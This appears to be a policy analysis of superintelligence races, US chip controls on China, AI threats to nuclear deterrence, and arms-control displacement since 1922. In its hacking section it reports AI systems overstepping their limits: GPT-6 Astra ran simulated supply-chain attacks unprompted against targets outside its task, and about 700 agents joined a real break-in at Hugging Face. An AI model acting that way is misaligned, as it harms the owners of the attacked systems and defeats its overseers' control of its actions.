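Suppose a state is losing the permitted competition and is considering a superintelligence bid. Score winning as 1 and ruin as 0, where ruin means losing control of the AI or provoking a catastrophic war. Staying behind scores *v*. The bid wins with probability 0.3 and ends in ruin with probability 0.2. Otherwise rivals sabotage it, which leaves the state slightly worse off than if it had never tried, at *v* − 0.1. The bid is worthwhile when

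0.3 + 0.5(*v* − 0.1) > *v*,

which is true when *v* is below 0.5. All these numbers are made up, but changing them shows what the temptation depends on.

| Case | Win | Sabotage | Ruin | Score for ruin | Bid pays when *v* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stronger deterrence | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ruin is worse | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.1 |
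| Both changes | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.08 | −1 | −0.2 |

Stronger deterrence makes bids much less tempting, but only because sabotage leaves a state worse off than *v*. If sabotage only returned the state to *v*, the threshold would be 0.6 however likely sabotage was, because a project that escaped it would still win three times for every two times it ended in ruin. Mild sabotage might therefore stop most bids without making them much less tempting.

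Making ruin worse lowers the threshold even further than the extra sabotage does. The only change in that row is how much the state minds losing control. Convincing a government that a runaway AI would be far worse than second place might therefore discourage a bid as much as better hackers would, and it wouldn't risk a war.

The threshold also depends on the value of winning. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* casts doubt on whether the race has a finish line, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If winning scored 0.6 because rivals would soon catch up, the threshold in the starting case would fall from 0.5 to 0.26.

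A real government wouldn't know any of these probabilities, and it might try again after a failure. It might also be more reckless than the arithmetic implies. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in experiments that people often take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

### How much risk a government would accept

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than risking nuclear war. In the worked example, someone who took the slogan literally would set *v* below zero. If two powers each ran an independent 20% risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 36%.

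They contrast this with the first atomic bomb test. Some scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton told Robert Oppenheimer that any chance above three in a million would be too high. The 20% chance of ruin in the worked example is about 67,000 times that limit.

Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), dates this exchange to the summer of 1942, when both men feared a German bomb. Compton wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Hendrycks and colleagues place the exchange after Germany's defeat, when his caution would be easy to explain because the United States no longer had a rival to beat. The earlier date makes the contrast they draw stronger, because Compton chose a strict limit while he thought he might be losing.

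The Compton case is still only one example. His figure of three in a million comes from an interview he gave in 1959. Calculations had soon suggested the danger was negligible, so nobody had to give up the bomb to respect his limit. An AI company can't do a comparable calculation, because nobody has a theory of AI that would give the probability of losing control to within a factor of ten, let alone show that it is below three in a million.

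### Japan in 1941 and the Soviet Union in the 1980s

Japan is the usual example of a state that gambled because it was losing. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Washington froze Japan's assets, and the freeze soon became an oil embargo. Japan had perhaps two years of oil in stock, and less if it went to war. In September the navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, compared the country to a patient who would slowly decline without an operation and might die during one. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, although many of its leaders doubted it could win a long war against a much larger economy.

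This fits Copeland's theory, and he uses the case himself. The embargo was meant to restrain Japan, but it also gave Japan a reason to hurry, because each month of waiting used up oil that the navy would need for a war.

Japan's leaders thought so little of the alternative to war partly because of the embargo, but also because the United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China. They regarded giving up their conquests there as a national humiliation. A government with more modest ambitions could have accepted American terms and gone on importing oil, so how bad it is to stay behind depends partly on what a government wants.

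The Soviet Union of the 1980s reacted very differently. Its economy had slowed, it was years behind in computing, and the Western allies restricted the technology it could buy. Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1987, announced a cut of 500,000 troops in 1988 and finished withdrawing from Afghanistan in 1989. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), argue that relative decline pushed Moscow to retrench. Copeland adds that Soviet leaders had come to expect better access to Western trade and technology.

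Nuclear weapons made retrenchment much safer for the Soviet Union than it would have been for Japan, because the Soviet Union could fall behind in computers without fearing an invasion. China has the same protection today. If its leaders came to believe that an American superintelligence would take that protection away, China's position would be more like Japan's, even if its industry were doing well.

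The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 makes its example less reassuring. Xi Jinping told Communist Party officials in 2012 that nobody in the Soviet party had been man enough to resist. A leader who learned from Gorbachev's example that the party should have resisted might consider quiet decline a very bad option.

Declining great powers have nevertheless retrenched more often than not. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) examined 18 cases of acute relative decline among great powers since 1870 and found retrenchment in at least 11. None of those powers thought that a single project might reverse its decline within a few years, so the record may understate the temptation of a superintelligence bid.

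### How far behind China is

Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* gives the commonly cited figure of about six months for the gap between American and Chinese models. The Asia Society puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, and notes that it narrowed while Washington was tightening its chip controls. Such estimates mostly compare released models, so the gap between laboratories may be wider.

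The gap in compute is larger. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites a forecast, made before the latest American controls, that the big Chinese cloud companies would lease nearly 4 gigawatts of datacentre capacity overseas by 2029. It puts domestic capacity in the United States at a projected 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

Chinese companies depend heavily on compute in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about a fifth of China's supply abroad, and about a third of what they could use to train the most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that nearly a quarter of the total supply is rented and another fifth comes from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that, before Washington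 moved to restrict this access, the institute thought renting could reach a third of China's supply by the end of 2027.

### The chip controls of 2025 and 2026

A Chinese official trying to predict future access to American chips would have found two years of US policy confusing. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could import. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* put the basic limit at nearly 50,000 H100s per country through 2027. The Trump administration said it would not enforce this "Diffusion Rule", but in May 2025 it issued guidance against using some of Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the guidance deprived other countries of their right to develop AI, according to Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying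 and protectionism'*.

The United States then loosened its export controls. In November 2025, soon after the two countries agreed a trade truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs the controls, suspended for a year a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that it would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China with case-by-case review. Under conditions published in the Federal Register, a company could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it shipped to customers in the United States.

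On 16 November 2026 Washington tightened them again, this time by restricting what Chinese companies could rent. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign datacentre if they know it gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of compute, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which is tiny by the standards of frontier training. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. Some datacentres already serving Chinese customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI" here means AI in general.)

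VOA also reports that Zhipu's next flagship model, planned for November, was already late, and that one source thought the rule could delay it into 2027. If Moonshot, another Chinese developer, lost all its overseas compute, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year.

How much the rule slows China depends on enforcement. ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10% of China's rented compute the rule blocks, the country's frontier compute would be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in ChinaTalk's headline would therefore require blocking more than half. But the rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems and does not yet clearly cover datacentres inside the United States. A week after the rule came out, Trump also helped to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent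 of chip controls.

### How Beijing responded

On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for talks, The Straits Times reported in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion that suppressed China's high-tech industries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

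A week later Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and its mineral controls had helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). A state with such leverage can bargain for better terms, an option the worked example leaves out. But the suspension lasts only until 27 January 2027, and the trade truce expires on 10 January. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

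In Copeland's terms, China depends on foreign compute and has reason to be pessimistic about getting it, but not enough to give up. So far its government has acted as if it still expects to bargain. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks Beijing's priority is to stop a "spiral" of further controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

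### Whether chip denial closes the outlet

Critics say the American chip controls shut China out of the competition that the proposal is supposed to leave open. Hendrycks and colleagues make this criticism hard to dismiss. They call AI chips the "currency of economic power" and expect countries with more chips to outcompete the others. They also write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If they are right, keeping China short of chips for years would put it at a disadvantage it would not accept.

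China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip that Washington will let it buy, so that Chinese companies use domestic chips instead, Hindustan Times reports. A government desperate for compute would presumably allow the imports. Beijing seems to think it can tolerate a chip shortage now in return for depending less on the United States later.

A state can't gamble on superintelligence without compute, which is the best reply to the charge that falling behind would push it to try. Chinese companies still rely on American chips, especially for training, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. Denying China chips may make it more willing to gamble but much less likely to succeed.

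Suppose, in the worked example, that China values its present position at 0.6, too high for a bid to be worthwhile, and that chip denial lowers this value to 0.3. If its chance of winning stayed at 0.3, China would now gamble. But suppose denial also cut that chance to 0.1, with the lost 0.2 becoming a chance that the project fails with the same result as sabotage. The threshold for gambling would then fall to 0.1, below the 0.3 value of China's position, so it still wouldn't gamble. If its chance of winning fell only to 0.25, the threshold would be about 0.43, and it would gamble. Mild or leaky controls could therefore be worse than either strict controls or none, because they would antagonise China without reducing its chance of success enough to deter a bid.

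Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, which could partly offset a shortage. Using the chips doesn't deplete them, as it did Japan's oil, but they lose value as better ones appear, so China has a similar but weaker reason to hurry. A laboratory short of compute might also use less of it for safety tests, which would raise the chance of ruin. Or it might try to steal models it no longer had the compute to train, and ChinaTalk warns that American laboratories now need better security for that reason.

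China may also regain the means to gamble. The bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. That share could rise just because foreign chips were no longer available, so it doesn't show that China will have enough compute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term, but that China's AI industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. If he is right, the reply is strongest over the next year or two. Towards the end of the decade, China might have enough of its own chips to attempt a bid, and might have spent several years resenting the need to make them.

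### A leader whose margin is shrinking

The United States could also be tempted to gamble on superintelligence if it expected to lose its lead. Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that dominant powers expecting a steep decline are the states most likely to start major wars. Burdette and Demelash's finding about AGI monopolies supports a similar conclusion.

American officials already talk as though losing the lead would be intolerable. In clips played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says he wants to make sure the United States keeps its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says it "cannot lose". The Americans had been pulling ahead for months when Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. After the release, a contributor to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* said everyone in the American AI community was now a little afraid.

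A leader has more to lose from a failed bid, but it also has a better chance of winning. Suppose its bid would win with probability 0.45, end in ruin with probability 0.15 and otherwise be sabotaged. With the original scores, bidding would be the better choice whenever the leader valued not bidding at less than about 0.68. A leader that expected to drop to second place could easily value not bidding below that.

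In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) show how a shrinking lead could also make a bid more dangerous. In their model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Its speed is its skill minus its care. The fastest team builds the first powerful AI, and its level of care is the probability that it avoids disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 in a disaster, where *e* is the degree of enmity between teams.

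Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader's care is *s*, the other team can overtake it only by being less careful than *s* − Δ. It will prefer to let the leader win unless *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, its expected score from losing. The most care the leader can afford is therefore

*s* = Δ/*e*,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's care is 0.6, so there is a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead halves, or the enmity doubles, the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

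This supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead buys time for safety, and it counts against the suggestion that close competition is safer. But the model leaves out sabotage and war, which a wide lead might provoke. *Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger increases as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, which is a problem for supporters of transparency. Inspections that revealed only whether a rival was complying, and not how far along it was, might avoid some of that danger.

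A leader can use chip controls to protect its lead without a superintelligence bid. In the race model, that should make the leader more careful, provided the controls don't create too much enmity. If they widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's care would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38. American officials can estimate how many months a chip rule will add to the lead, but they have no comparable way to estimate how much worse it will make second place look to Beijing.

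## Whether dominance short of superintelligence is safe

Beijing would judge second place partly by what Washington could do to China with AI well short of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend competing for economic and military strength, yet in a figure on threats to national security they warn of "destabilizing bids for economic and military dominance". They also count next-generation drones and AI-enabled cyberweapons among possible "superweapons". A state that followed their advice very successfully could end up with dominance or weapons that they consider dangerous.

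Hendrycks and colleagues describe two tiers of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without disrupting their nuclear deterrents, for instance by using a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. With a strategic monopoly, it could also neutralise those deterrents. Superintelligence might be the fastest way to either, but neither requires it by definition. If superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI, as Hendrycks and colleagues write, one of them might sabotage a rival's ordinary military programme for the same reasons it would sabotage a superintelligence bid.

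### What nuclear weapons protect

James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that nuclear powers would stay safe from invasion even in a world of very advanced AI. He starts from the fact that before nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, a country's safety depended on the size of its armed forces, and so on its population and economy. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. America's enormous advantage also hasn't noticeably helped it to make Kim Jong Un give those weapons up.

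Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome. Subnuclear dominance would therefore be most useful in disputes that the weaker side didn't consider vital, and most dangerous in disputes such as Taiwan, where both sides care a great deal.

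To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop those that survived. Suppose the rival had 100 submarines and launchers and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each. If those chances were independent, the attacker would have about a 37% chance of destroying all 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To raise that to 90%, it would need about a 99.9% chance against each target. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since one software fault could save dozens of targets, and nobody could find such faults by rehearsing the attack.

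Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable, and they cite a comparison between people speculating about superintelligence and gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The objection is fair against Fearon's claims about superintelligence, but it has less force against his argument about weaker AI, where engineers can at least name the sensors and missiles an attack would need.

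### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might help find them. Software could combine faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the magnetic field, and from satellites that look for a wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then help track the submarine.

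The evidence that AI would let an attacker find and destroy a rival's nuclear-armed submarines is weak. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) assessed AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. It found that only AI that processes passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, improved detection, and that the improvement was incremental. Navies can also jam sensors or mislead them by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy pointed out that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine would have gained very little.

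But Sanchez's conclusion applies to submarines that are survivable today, and China's may not be. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol at a time, and that these submarines are about 100 times noisier than American and Russian ones. In a crisis, American and allied forces would probably confine them to waters from which their missiles couldn't reach most of the United States. China's deterrent would then rest largely on land-based mobile missiles.

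AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. In most unclassified models, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. A launcher that drives at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where a satellite saw it half an hour ago, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI cut the delay to five minutes, the area would shrink to about 79 square kilometres.

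China can respond cheaply. A launcher that drove twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large, at least on open ground. Crews can hide launchers in tunnels, cover roads with netting and build decoys. In a war, China could also attack the satellites that track the launchers.

Any limit on superintelligence would still allow AI that analyses images, which might weaken China's deterrent much more than America's. China would probably respond by building more missiles and keeping them on higher alert. It is also trying to find American submarines. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a five-layer network of sensors that runs from the seabed to space. Such networks could also help China protect its own submarines.

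### Missile defence

A missile shield has less than 30 minutes to track warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, tell them from decoys and hit them. AI could help with the tracking and sorting, but an attacker can run misleading missile tests so that AI trained on them learns the wrong patterns. An attacker can also add decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

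Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that AI could reverse these economics. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The leading country could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit and large satellite constellations to hunt for submarines. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, the defender could outbuild the attacker.

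That would be a hundredfold fall. The tenfold fall he predicts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys. His evidence doesn't quite support a tenfold fall either. In the accounts he examines of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, making and launching products accounted for 31–51% of spending. Even if AI did all the research and administration for nothing, the companies would still spend about a third to a half as much as before.

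Some production costs would also fall. Pimpale notes that a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He may be right that military hardware will get much cheaper, but cheaper hardware alone would not be enough to build a shield that changed the nuclear balance.

Fearon adds that a missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb on a boat. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel long distances, and a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's cities in advance. These options make a deterrent hard to neutralize, but they are dangerous. A hidden bomb might go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands, and a state that found one in its own capital could easily think an attack had begun.

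### Hacking and the evidence of 2026

An AI that finds flaws in software and writes the code to exploit them could attack far more systems at once than human hackers can. Nuclear command networks would still be difficult targets. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Hackers might delay a response long enough to help with a wider attack, but they couldn't test their code on the real network without alarming its owner.

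Power grids, hospitals and ports are easier targets, and AI's ability to attack such systems grew quickly in 2026. In February OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability, as a precaution. In September it named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model in *Path to Astra*. The 2025 edition of its safety framework reserved that level for models that could either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

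The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, provides evidence from outside OpenAI. In May its researchers found that models' hacking ability was growing faster than the earlier trend. In September, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the institute had tested Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

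Astra made these attacks without being asked, on targets outside its task, so the test measured its disobedience as well as its skill. A general would hesitate to use a weapon that chose its own targets. The institute's targets were also simulated, but the break-in at Hugging Face in July was real, and METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in it.

Astra's commercial release probably did little to shift military power. OpenAI says that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and it planned to limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers. Any shift came from training the model, which gave an American company an ability that American intelligence agencies would want and that China could not buy. This probably gives the United States an advantage in espionage and sabotage until Chinese developers catch up or defenders use similar models to find and repair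 security flaws.

To gain subnuclear dominance, an attacker would need to break into many different systems, stay there unnoticed and cause damage that engineers couldn't quickly repair. It would also have to believe that its victim wouldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, and American generals have hinted that the United States might. Utilities can make such an attack harder by keeping manual controls and separating their most important machines from the internet.

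Fearon suggests that hacking could help keep the peace. If each military suspected that the other had broken into its systems, neither could be confident that a complicated operation would work, and each might be more reluctant to start one. This depends on the two sides being about equally good at hacking. A country that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its rival's networks would have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least briefly.

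### Drones at scale

Most drones still need an operator and a radio link, which the enemy can jam. AI could let one person direct hundreds of drones that keep working without a signal. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. Fearon expects AI to favour the defender on land, because attacking troops have to cross open ground where drones can see them. An invasion fleet heading for Taiwan would be exposed too, but better targeting could also help China disable American bases and ships in the first hours of a war.

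Drones are one of the safer parts of the permitted competition because armies can respond to them with jamming, nets and cheap interceptors, and by spreading out their forces. Armies would also usually have some warning, since a country that wanted millions of drones would have to build the factories first.

Subnuclear weapons can still threaten nuclear forces. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to destroy bombers at airfields, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and its submarines and missiles were unharmed. But the attack shows that a state can use subnuclear weapons to damage part of a nuclear deterrent, so a rival can't tell from the type of weapon whether its owner wants dominance only below the nuclear level or over nuclear forces too.

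### Faster decisions and the fear of a first strike

The defence analyst Paul Scharre has warned that automated military systems could start a "flash war" by reacting to one another, much as trading programs helped cause the crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. One side's system might mistake a patrol for an attack and fire, and the other side's system might return fire before any officer understood what had happened. No one has the authority to halt two hostile armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

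Nobody has seen a flash war, so the evidence comes mostly from false alarms that people caught. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a night in September 1983 when a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike and the officer on duty didn't believe it. The Soviet Union also used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Its bias contributed to another scare that year, when Soviet commanders raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

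AI might make early warning more accurate, reducing both false alarms and missed attacks. But Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that it makes nuclear decisions faster, more opaque and more biased. Kenneth Payne, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, suggests that an AI that assumed its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

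The obvious countermeasure is to keep people in charge of the decision to fire, the subject of a 2026 statement on human control of military AI. A state may find this hard to honour if it expects to lose any exchange with its rival in which its weapons must wait for a person to decide. An officer with two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may also have little control.

Mueller's reply to Fearon, that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could start a war, is more worrying when leaders have little time to check. Let *F* be the damage a leader expects from a nuclear war that his own side starts, *S* the damage if the enemy starts it, and *r* the chance that the enemy is about to attack. Ignoring everything except damage, it makes sense to strike first when

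*r* > *F*/*S*.

If retaliation is certain and equally terrible either way, *F* and *S* are almost the same, and the leader should strike only if he is almost sure the enemy is about to attack. But if he believes that AI targeting would let him halve the damage by going first, he should strike if he thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 50%. His rival, knowing this, has more reason to expect an attack and so to strike first.

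Fearon largely accepts the point. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and sees a greater risk in an intense crisis between two states that fear each other. He advises making nuclear forces harder to destroy, which would reduce the advantage of striking first. But Pimpale expects states to respond to the mere prospect of a disarming strike by building bigger arsenals, relying more on launching as soon as sensors report an attack, and targeting the AI and semiconductor industries behind the threat. Satellites and interceptors could therefore trigger the sabotage that was meant to deter superintelligence bids.

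### Economic dominance

A country might also pull so far ahead economically that its rival lost hope of resisting it. Suppose two economies start out the same size and one keeps growing at 3% a year.

| Leader's growth rate | Leader's relative size after 5 years | After 10 years | Years until it is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 36 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 10.3 | 3 |

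A two-point gap gives the slower country decades to adapt. The second row resembles the period from 1978 to 2010, when China grew at nearly 10% a year and the United States at about 3%. Relations eventually got worse, but there was no war. However, China started far behind, and an equal rival growing that fast might have caused more alarm.

No large economy has ever grown at 30% a year. If AI made that possible for one country, within five years it could match its rival's military budget while spending less than a third of the share of national income that its rival spends. It would still have to turn the money into weapons, but its rival would have much less time to respond than the United States had to respond to China's rise.

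*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers what happens if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger. A country that starts slightly earlier would then get further and further ahead, whereas two countries growing at the same steady rate would keep the same relative sizes. The essay argues that the leader could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to.

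A simple version shows how extreme the acceleration would have to be. In it, the leader's output is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the number of years left before the formula gives infinite output, and its rival follows the same path a year later. The leader's output is then (*x* + 1)/*x* times its rival's, which is 1.25 times with four years left and twice with one year left. To produce 99% of the two countries' combined output, the leader would have to get within four days of the end, when its output would be nearly 400 times what it was four years before the end. Shortages of land, energy or machinery would surely slow growth long before that. A threefold or fivefold advantage is much easier to imagine, and could be enough to frighten a rival.

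Political scientists disagree about whether such shifts cause war. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler found that the strongest powers had fought one another only when one was overtaking another, and that war broke out in five of the ten cases where this happened. In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison counted 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. Both studies rely on few cases, most of them from before nuclear weapons, and critics dispute how Allison chose his.

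They also fit AI imperfectly. If the United States used AI to extend its lead, China would not be overtaking it. Organski and Kugler's theory implies that such a clear imbalance is fairly peaceful because the weaker side knows it would lose. Theories of preventive war, such as Levy's, suggest the opposite.

Robert Powell's 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem* helps reconcile them. In his model, a declining state can usually do better by bargaining than by fighting, because war destroys things the two sides could otherwise share. It fights only if power is shifting so fast that its rival can't compensate it now for what it will lose later, and can't credibly promise to do so in future. The more destructive a war would be, the larger the shift needed to cause it.

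A war between nuclear powers would be so destructive that even very fast growth might not provoke one by itself. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, but the United States still can't force Russia to give way on matters Russia considers vital. A growth gap would be much more alarming if the weaker country expected the stronger one to spend its new wealth on hunting the weaker country's submarines and shooting down its missiles.

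## What the naval and missile treaties did to the competition they limited

If governments deterred superintelligence bids, the money, chips and researchers would go elsewhere, perhaps into the satellites and interceptors that threaten a rival's nuclear weapons. Something similar happened when governments limited battleships in 1922, and missiles and missile defences in 1972. They left other weapons unrestricted, and some of the competition moved into those, an effect known as displacement. Sometimes it moved into cheaper or safer weapons, and sometimes into the weapon that mattered most in the next war.

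### Battleships in 1922

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning fleets of enormous new battleships. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap American ships if the others would scrap theirs, and five powers signed a treaty the following February. It limited aircraft carriers and "capital ships", meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. The treaty's text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives these ceilings:

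| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set ceilings on the total capital-ship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions none of the five countries could start building one for ten years. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, wrote on Arms Control Wonk in 2012 that the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000.

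The treaty had no inspectors. Governments promised to tell one another when they started a replacement ship and how large it would be, and a battleship was hard to hide from foreigners because it spent years in a shipyard.

Countries could still compete in cruisers and submarines because the negotiators couldn't agree on how to limit them. Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted, and the argument grew so heated that the conference gave up on limiting their numbers, according to the history blog Naval Gazing (2018). It limited only each cruiser's size, to 10,000 tons, and its guns, to 8 inches, figures taken from Britain's existing Hawkins class. Britain also tried to ban submarines, but France objected.

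### Cruisers, submarines and carriers

Navies soon treated the maximum size for a cruiser as the normal size. They competed by building submarines and "treaty cruisers" of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. According to Pen & Sword's summary of its naval history *Warships After London*, France and Japan in particular used these ships to make up for their inferiority in capital ships. Krepon calls the ten-year break in battleship building a "fiction" because the competition had only moved to other types of ship.

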